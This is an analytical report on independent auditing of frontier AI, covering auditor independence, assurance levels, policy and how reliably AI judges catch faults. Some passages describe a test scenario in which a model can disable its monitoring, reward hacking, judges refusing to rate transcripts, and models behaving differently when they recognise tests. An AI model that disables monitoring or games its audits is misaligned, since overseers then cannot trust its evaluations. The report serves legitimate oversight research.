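Someone can get an undeserved clean report by defeating only one part of the audit. An auditor whom the company controls will approve whatever the company wants, an auditor that runs on the same model as the agent it audits will overlook the same faults, and forged records will support any conclusion. A high grade on one part therefore cannot make up for a low grade on another. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor and guarantees its access by law, but the auditor uses the company's model to read the agent's account of its own work. The grades are (3, 0, 0), and the overall grade is 0.

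This argument depends on an opponent who knows which part is weak and can exploit it. Against other opponents, the lowest grade may understate an audit's usefulness. For example, the external firm that shares the agent's model family gets an overall grade of 0 but would report 90% of rewritten logs.

Taking the minimum also assumes that a 1 for control is as bad as a 1 for technology or evidence, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the rubric does not guarantee. The three grades are separate ordinal scales, so the problem is similar to multiplying ranks in a risk score. If the rubric's designers had put a second internal team in the same category as self-review, the overall grade for the internal audit with different technology would drop from 1 to 0 without any change to the audit itself.

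The modelled rates show the same weakness. That internal audit has an overall grade of 1, and its worst rate across the four faults is 51.6%. An audit with grades of (2, 2, 2), the suggested minimum for high-risk uses, has a worst rate of 45.8%. A buyer who looked only at the overall grade would choose the audit that performs worse in the model.

Ghanem and Al-Bander compared several ways of combining the grades across all 64 possible audits. Averaging the three grades overrated 92.2% of the audits relative to their worst-case rates, and taking the minimum overrated 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overrated only 15.6% but underrated more audits than the minimum did. They keep the minimum largely because it shows which part of the audit is weakest, and they require auditors to publish all three grades beside it. The three grades are more useful to a reader, because "Grade 1" might describe either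 an internal team with excellent records or a regulator's auditor with records that can be altered, and these problems need different repairs.

### Access and depth: AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with no ties to the company may still see too little to reach a sound conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. That confidence depends mainly on what the auditor can examine and for how long.

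| Level | Typical length | Access | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface; some internal information about that system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
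| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor of the invented model would run private tests and compare the results with the 0.4%, but would mostly have to believe the company's description of the 1,000 runs. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat a sample of the runs, read internal records to see whether staff followed the release gate, and check that the tested model is the one on sale. An AAL-3 auditor would be there while the company made the decision. At AAL-4, the auditor would look for signs that the company had staged the evidence.

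In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels possibly several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

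They also warn that an audit's findings can be accurate for what it examined but not for the company as a whole. An auditor may clear the public product while a riskier internal version runs with wider permissions. Or the company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so the system in use is no longer the one the auditor approved. They therefore want audits to cover the whole company and conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change.

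Assurance levels and independence grades measure different things, so a report could usefully state both. An auditor with full access to a company's logs may still be reading logs that the company has edited. The two schemes partly overlap, since Brundage and colleagues require more independence at higher assurance levels. Ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures are enough at AAL-1, while AAL-3 requires that funding come from someone other than the audited company. They give much less attention to shared technology. They call for several teams with no common dependencies only at AAL-4, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 while using a judge from the same model family as the audited model.

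### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The largest current pledge lets the companies appoint their own auditors. In September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

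Desai objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right that these rules are missing. An auditor whom a company selects and pays can earn at most a 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, and the accord does not mention the other two grades.

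The auditor also has the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". In the invented example, an auditor could confirm that the pipeline blocks any model with a flag rate above 1%, as its designers intended, but might never ask how many unsafe runs the judge misses or why the limit is 1%.

In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), describes the role of both the internal team and the external auditor as "to monitor model safety". If the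 auditor does the monitoring, somebody else will have to assess whether it works.

AEF-1, an early standard for evaluating frontier AI, bans tying an auditor's fee to the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer may need the developer's goodwill to get access again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that do not make auditors directly dependent on the companies they audit.

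Auditors can also limit their dependence by having many clients. Other industries commonly consider an auditor too dependent on a client once that client provides 10 or 15% of its annual fees. This limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, which has few developers. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other clients would receive about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that auditors may need clients outside frontier AI.

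### Who may speak and publish

An audit helps outsiders only if the auditor can tell them what it found. In the summer of 2026, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a three-week trial of what the company calls embedded assessment. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The trial's length matched AAL-1, although some of the access went deeper than that level.

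OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose what it removed. They had been free to do so in some earlier evaluations and expected more openness in future ones. A company has good reason to hide the details of a security flaw, but readers of the summary cannot tell whether it removed text for that reason or to soften a conclusion. Letting the evaluators say how much is missing, and whether it affects their verdict, would solve most of this problem without revealing the flaw.

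OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Anthropic had already pledged to embed evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought the terms might satisfy the weaker White House accord.

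NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because staff can tell an evaluator what it has missed.

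OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. It also said that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for conflict disclosures, waiting periods, disputes and publication. Written procedures are better than private understandings, but if employees need approval before they can speak freely, the company has some influence over what the assessors hear.

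The four organisations also have different jobs. According to ITPro, Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its discoveries. This work is closer to consulting than to auditing, and Goodfire would be poorly placed to audit a model it had helped to debug.

Evaluators have published findings that developers might prefer to keep private. In November, METR released a report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development, which caused concern in the field.

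### OpenAI's dismissals

Evaluators depend on insiders who explain the records and point out what to look at. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the incident. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had objected to their dealings with outside evaluators.

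Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

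Mikita Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Jasmine Wang says she was dismissed for a different reason, her access to an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

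OpenAI disputes all this. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

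The public record does not show who is right, because OpenAI has not published the details and the researchers' accounts rest largely on what they say they were told. Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI signed up in November.

The dispute matters for audits whichever account is correct. Employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired have a reason to say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out. A company also needs to protect its secrets and be able to discipline people who leak them. Written rules on what staff may tell an auditor would protect both sides. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the higher levels, letting auditors interview anyone relevant.

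### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or medical use, to have a conformity assessment before sale. Depending on the system, either the developer or a notified body does the assessment. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national government has designated to certify products. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an internal assessment a 1 for control and a notified body a 3. The 3 seems too high, because developers can generally choose their notified body and pay its fees, which is a 2 under the rubric's wording. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

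The Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models but lets developers do them internally. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commit to independent external evaluations, except when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or when they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Act also allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which comes closest to a 3 for control.

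California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in their release reports how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use any. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence covers only who controls the auditor, so an auditor could use the same model family as the tool. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a subtitle on independent verification.

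### Licensed private verifiers and the credit-rating comparison

Some reformers want governments to license private organisations to verify AI companies' safety claims. The government would decide what verifiers must establish and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work, while the verifiers would develop the tests. The reformers favour private organisations because these can hire specialists and change their methods faster than most public agencies. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for private auditors, but would add an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

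Credit-rating agencies show how licensing AI verifiers could go wrong. They are private firms that judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. For decades before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators officially recognised the leading agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, so issuers needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it. An agency that graded strictly risked losing business to a more lenient one. Before the crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Licensed AI verifiers might face the same pressure, and a licence could give a lenient verdict the government's authority.

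Supporters can reply that the fault lay in who chose and paid the raters, and that a licensing scheme need not repeat it. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies and pay them from a levy on the whole industry. A strict verifier would then not lose clients, which removes the main incentive to be lenient. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the verifiers' work, and verifiers could be liable for negligent reports.

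The reply works only if the final law keeps those conditions, and licensing alone supplies none of them. A verifier could also spend years approving models with a small chance of catastrophe before anything went wrong, whereas bonds default often enough to expose a rating agency that is regularly too generous. Inspectors would therefore have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many each verifier finds.

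## How well AI models audit AI work

Planting known faults and counting how many an inspector finds is also a good way to test AI auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) offers 56 models for this purpose. Researchers planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each model, and an investigator agent has to identify it by talking to the model. They found that an agent can have a tool that points to the hidden behaviour and still fail to use it well.

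Outside such exercises, AI auditors usually work on cases where nobody knows the right answers. Some examine how a model behaves, as in Anthropic's 4,100 test sessions, and others read what a model has produced, such as a program or a research report.

### How an automated behavioural audit works

Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the non-profit took over Petri's development in May 2026. Anthropic said the move would keep Petri independent of any AI lab.

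In an audit, models fill three roles: auditor, target and judge. They work as in Anthropic's test sessions, with the auditor simulating the user and the tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives the current default settings. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a scenario and the behaviour to test. Petri includes more than 170 of these. The auditor also writes the target's standing instructions, and the conversation can last up to 30 turns. The judge then scores the transcript on 38 dimensions, citing specific messages to justify its scores.

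One of the seeds in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) has the auditor pose as a hospital administrator who wants help with a patient's case. The files include a memo saying that managers monitor treatment recommendations and will shut down any system that favors expensive treatments. The target can edit the file that controls the monitoring. The judge can then check whether the target switched off the monitoring before recommending an expensive treatment.

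People still have to think of the scenarios. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were good at varying a seed scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones. The results are therefore comparisons over a chosen set of scenarios. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

### How accurate the scores are

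An automated audit can miss a bad behaviour because the auditor never provokes it or because the judge fails to recognise it in the transcript. Neither the 2025 launch post nor Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which compared ten newer models, gives an accuracy figure measured against human verdicts. The launch post does report on consistency, finding that when the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85.

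*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested Petri's "concerning" score without labelled answers. For the judge and auditor pairs the study considered reliable, the score had an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most of the variation in the score came from the target model, with small contributions from the auditor and judge. These results support using the score to compare models, although some of Petri's other scores failed the same test.

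What the auditor is given to read can change a score a great deal. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, had Petri look for reward hacking, which in their setting meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read transcripts of the target's attempts at a related benchmark. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of this increase, so the transcripts probably helped more by suggesting a test than by providing knowledge of the target. In another pairing, giving the auditor an unrelated software project, which other researchers had recommended for realism, lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours tested. Still, a developer could get a low reward-hacking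 score without intending to mislead, just by making a reasonable choice about what the auditor reads.

Comparisons with human labels measure how well the judge does its part of an audit. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, compared its judge with five human annotators on 100 records of agents at work. The judge caught all 57 violations on which the annotators were unanimous. It also flagged 9 of the 26 runs that the majority considered acceptable, though one or two annotators had also flagged eight of those nine. An expert then labelled 100 more runs that had failed a mechanical check, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had cleared. The expert found real violations in 36 of the flagged runs and in none of the cleared ones. This is a good result for recall, but with only 50 cleared runs checked, the violation rate among runs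 the judge clears could still be as high as about 6%.

Human labels can also be wrong. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three judges on ten audits each. One judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question, and it agreed with the person on 7 of 10 audits. The researchers attributed the disagreements to the person, who had ignored edits that seemed unimportant even though the rubric counted any edit. They add that ten audits per judge can reveal only large errors.

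AI judges sometimes refuse to rate a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two models rated the auditor's behavior in 893 Petri transcripts. Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them (14%), and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of the transcripts Opus 5 declined were about weapons of mass destruction or hacking, where a missed failure could do the most harm. If the judge in the invented example refused at the same rate, about 141 of the 1,000 runs would have no grade. A pipeline that counted those runs as unflagged would still report 0.4%.

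### Errors that checkers share

Adding a second judge seems an obvious remedy, and it would be a very good one if the two judges made unrelated mistakes. Suppose that each misses a certain kind of fault with probability p. Unrelated checkers would both miss it with probability p². If their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, p(1 − p) is the variance of one checker's result, and multiplying it by ρ gives the covariance, which is the extra chance that both miss together. The total rises from p² when ρ is 0 to p when ρ is 1, at which point the second checker adds nothing. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.44, the total is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496, so about 5% of the faults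 get past both checkers, compared with 1% if their misses were uncorrelated.

A related formula gives the number of independent checkers that a panel is worth. It asks how many independent checkers would have an average vote as stable as that of n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

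Correlated errors weaken an audit most when the checkers are good. The hypothetical judge missed 9 of the 12 unsafe runs, so its miss rate p is 0.75. Adding a second judge of the same quality would leave about 6.8 of the 12 undetected if the judges' errors were independent, and about 7.7 if the correlation ρ were 0.44. Both judges are so poor that the audit would be inadequate even with independent errors.

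*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the source of the 0.44 value, tested nine models from seven families as judges. In the main experiment, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. In a second experiment, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent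 judges.

Although the sentence pairs were often ambiguous, reasonable disagreement with the majority doesn't fully explain the judges' errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges, and the second experiment had definite right answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse.

It is less clear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. In Kohli's main experiment, models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, using 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every member. In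 *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

These results favour mixing model families, but they don't support treating a mixed panel as independent. The lower of the two detection rates that Ghanem and Al-Bander's model gives for an external audit (45.8%, against 77.3%) therefore looks more realistic.

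Software engineers had the same problem decades before language models. Some had proposed making systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions written independently to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists explained that some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs fail on the same ones even if they share no code.

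Two checkers will tend to miss the same faults if some faults are harder for both. Suppose each checker misses 55% of hard faults and 5% of easy ones, and one fault in ten is hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 3.3% of all faults. This is over three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. The same calculation would apply to a human checker and an AI one. Models that share training data may have further errors in common. In Kohli's main experiment, how hard an item was for humans explained only 7 to 14% of the panel's shortfall, although the items that are hard for models may not be the ones that are hard for people.

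Self-preference is a separate problem, in which a judge may detect a fault in text like its own and still grade the text generously. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measured bias of 0.52 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 means no preference for its own text. In Anthropic's first Petri tests, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. A panel of judges can average out this bias if only one of them has it.

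### CrossAudit and AI-written code

When the work being audited is a program, hidden tests can provide the ground truth needed to measure an auditor's recall. In November 2026, Dong used this method to test CrossAudit, which requires the auditor to come from a different vendor than the model that wrote the work (*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, 2026).

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short programming problems, with some of the tests visible to it. The study discarded solutions that failed the visible tests. Of the rest, it classed the 110 that failed the hidden tests as defective and the 910 that passed as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then audited all the defective programs and a random 150 of the correct ones, reading each program eight times along with the specification and the visible tests. The study counted a program as flagged if at least one of the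 eight readings produced a finding serious enough to block it.

A single reading by the model caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0% (95% interval 20.0 to 40.7%) and also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. More readings would probably have caught more, since the eighth still added 1.9 percentage points of recall. But if each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defective program, eight would have caught about 60%, so the model tends to miss the same defects when it reads a program again.

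These figures cover only defects that the visible tests missed, so recall across all mistakes in AI-written code would be different. The hidden tests also had gaps. Three different auditors missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in all 20 readings, and two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the program should have done in 44 of those 57. This is weak evidence, because one of the raters was the AI agent that ran the study and nobody planned the analysis in advance. If the raters were right, the auditors could not have identified many of the missed defects from the material they had.

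The comparison between vendors is easy to misread. Dong replaced the auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Haiku from the same company, and recall fell from 30.0% to 3.6%. It would be tempting to conclude that models cannot see faults in their own family's code. But Sonnet also blocked far less of the correct code, and the order reverses if every finding counts, including minor ones:

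| Findings counted | Auditor | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking only | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Blocking only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any | GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Any | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet may have been more reluctant to call a problem serious. The models' settings also differed. CrossAudit set Sonnet's temperature to 0, so its eight readings were nearly identical and the later ones could add little, while the OpenAI model's readings varied. After a single reading, the gap was 10 points instead of 26. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of ability from the effects of strictness and settings, and it doesn't establish whether auditors should avoid their own vendor's work.

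One sentence added to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover, made it flag many more programs, both defective and correct. Over eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of defective programs flagged rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, and the share of correct programs flagged rose from 16.0% to 36.7%. In a smaller experiment, Haiku revised its programs after the audit, and the extra sentence raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 12.1. Because that interval includes zero, it is less clear that the programs improved. An auditor's advertised recall is therefore hard to interpret without its false-positive rate and the instructions it was given.

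### Checking scientific results and data

CrossAudit also runs deterministic checks. One of these requires a scientific report to cite the file and passage each number came from, and ordinary code then confirms that the number matches its source. Dong built 74 small reports from correct programs and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed, and in the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number. A separate experiment used 280 small tables of physical-science data, half of them with a planted fault such as mixed units or duplicated rows. The deterministic check in that experiment was a program written from the data's documentation. The AI auditor read every item four times.

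| Items | Number | Flagged by deterministic checks | Flagged by AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent reports | 49 | 49 | Not measured separately |
| Consistent fabrications | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Unaltered reports | 74 | 0 | 12 |
| Faulty data tables | 140 | 92 | 65 |
| Clean data tables | 140 | 0 | 4 |

The deterministic check of sources caught every inconsistency but none of the consistent fabrications, as its design would suggest. The AI auditor found most of the fabrications by working out the answer itself. In one case, it calculated from the code that a quantity reported as 1,000 should be 1. Two of its 23 flags rested on faulty calculations. Its result for the 49 inconsistent reports doesn't measure its own ability, because it had already seen the deterministic check's findings.

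Rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report is another deterministic way to find fabrications. This check missed four faults where the altered number was so close to zero that the comparison treated it as unchanged. Repeating the calculation therefore usually exposes a fabrication that is consistent across documents, which a check that only compares documents cannot detect.

On the data tables, the two methods caught different faults and together flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables. The auditor detected, for example, that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. It missed every table with duplicated rows and every table with a shuffled target column, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows. Code can easily make such comparisons if somebody has thought to write the check.

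In Dong's project, 8 of the auditor's 12 flags on unaltered reports proved correct on inspection. The auditor had found real mistakes the experimenters made when building the reports, such as a wrong unit label, so the measured false-positive rate of 16% overstates how often it was wrong. Measuring a judge's false positives accurately requires reading the flags before counting them as false.

Framing also affected the results of a third experiment, on programs that each solved one step of a research problem. When the instructions presented the whole problem as the task, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, some of them for not solving the whole problem. Naming the step as the task cut the share of correct programs flagged to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

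### Can AI check AI?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when one model judges another, or a model examines its own uncertainty, the result reflects the models' internal states rather than whether the answer is true. They call this "AI evaluating AI, with no external ground truth." If training has taught a model an error, every further sample will repeat it. Wang's proof that machine grades alone guarantee nothing supports their argument, and the nine judges who agreed on wrong answers illustrate the problem.

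An AI auditor can still add evidence. The auditor that recalculated a result used the program itself, which does not depend on the auditor's judgment, and a reader could verify its flag by running the code. Models also share only some of their errors. With correlations of 0.2 to 0.6, a second model will catch some of what the first one missed.

The opposite claim, that AI can audit AI, is also too broad. The CrossAudit figures can be used to estimate how much a clean verdict lowers the risk. Of the programs that passed the visible tests, 10.8% were defective. Among those that the auditor also passed in all eight readings, the share would be about 9.2%, so the audit reduces the risk only slightly. If 10.8% of a set of scientific reports were consistent fabrications, the share among reports the AI auditor passed would be about 1%. That figure may be too low because the fabrications were planted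 in small reports, but the contrast with programs is still large.

The most likely explanation is that the reports came with enough material to settle the question and many of the programs did not. Dong tried to test this by adding a missing rule to the specifications of 32 defective programs that every auditor had passed. Correct diagnoses rose from 0 to 9, all in cases where the added rule agreed with the hidden tests rather than contradicted them. But the nine came from only five problems, so the result could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

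For behavioural audits, this would make some verdicts much more dependable than others. An auditor can check the transcript to see whether an agent switched off the monitoring. But judging whether the agent's medical advice was acceptable requires a standard that the rubric may not supply, and a second model's agreement would not make up for its absence.

Dong's project is itself a test of AI checking AI, since Claude designed, ran and analysed the studies under Dong's direction and GPT-6 Astra reviewed each report with access to the raw records. The reviews found real errors, including data loaded from the wrong population. They were good at recomputing figures but unreliable on what the figures meant. In one study, the auditor made 384 readings of the wrong programs. Every automated check passed because the checks only confirmed that all the experimental conditions showed the same program.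 Claude eventually noticed that a program on a rating sheet returned the value its tests had supposedly rejected. No human rated or adjudicated anything in the project, so its figures on what the auditors missed depend partly on the same kind of AI judgement it was measuring.

### Human sign-off and comprehension audits

Developers often answer such doubts by having a person approve the result. CrossAudit, for example, can send an AI auditor's objection to a person if no deterministic check supports it. At the rates for general code, an AI auditor would flag about 179 of 1,020 programs, and 33 of those would be defective. It would miss another 77 defective programs, which the reviewer would never see. The reviewer would be right to reject about four flags in five, but might get used to rejecting them.

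A person can also approve work without understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this is becoming common at AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also said that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

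In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for a piece of work rather than the work itself. An independent auditor picks and studies a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. The people who directed the work and accepted its results then explain it without help from AI, in a meeting like a thesis defence. No one person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each important part.

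Team members must know in depth the design, what the code does and how the team produced it. For the main findings and the analysis, good familiarity is enough. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, it stops developing that contribution and any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem, though it can appeal. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Auditing a sample keeps the cost down, and every team has a reason to prepare because it could be selected.

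The evidence that human review is declining comes from leading open-source AI projects, which Bodkin and colleagues followed up to June 2026. The projects produced more code, and the number of human review comments per line fell. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. These findings are consistent with a decline in review, but comments per line is an indirect measure. If AI writes twice as much code and people make the same number of comments, the rate halves even though nobody is reviewing less. Reviewers may also leave routine remarks to software or discuss changes elsewhere. Open-source projects also may not reflect what happens inside frontier companies.

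Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence that relying on AI weakens understanding. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. However, an expert who directs agents in a familiar field may lose less understanding.

A team could pass a comprehension audit and still be wrong, since people can explain a flawed design fluently. The auditors would also need to understand the work well enough to recognise a poor explanation, and might be tempted to ask an AI model to help them prepare. In the invented example, a comprehension audit would not reveal the nine unsafe runs that the judge missed, but it could show whether anyone on the team knew how the 1,000 situations were chosen, what the judge counted as unsafe, and whether anybody had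 measured its recall.

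## When the audited model can affect its own audit

An auditor could judge every transcript correctly and still report a misleading score, because a model may behave differently when it notices a test. The argument runs as follows:

1. A release decision relies on a test score to predict how a model will behave in use.
2. The prediction is sound only if the model behaves in the test as it would in similar situations in use.
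3. Models can often tell tests from use.
4. Some models behave differently when they can tell.
5. For those models, the score may be too favourable or too harsh, and the score alone does not show which.

The first two premises follow from what the score is for. The other two are claims about particular models, and researchers have tested both.

### How often models recognise a test

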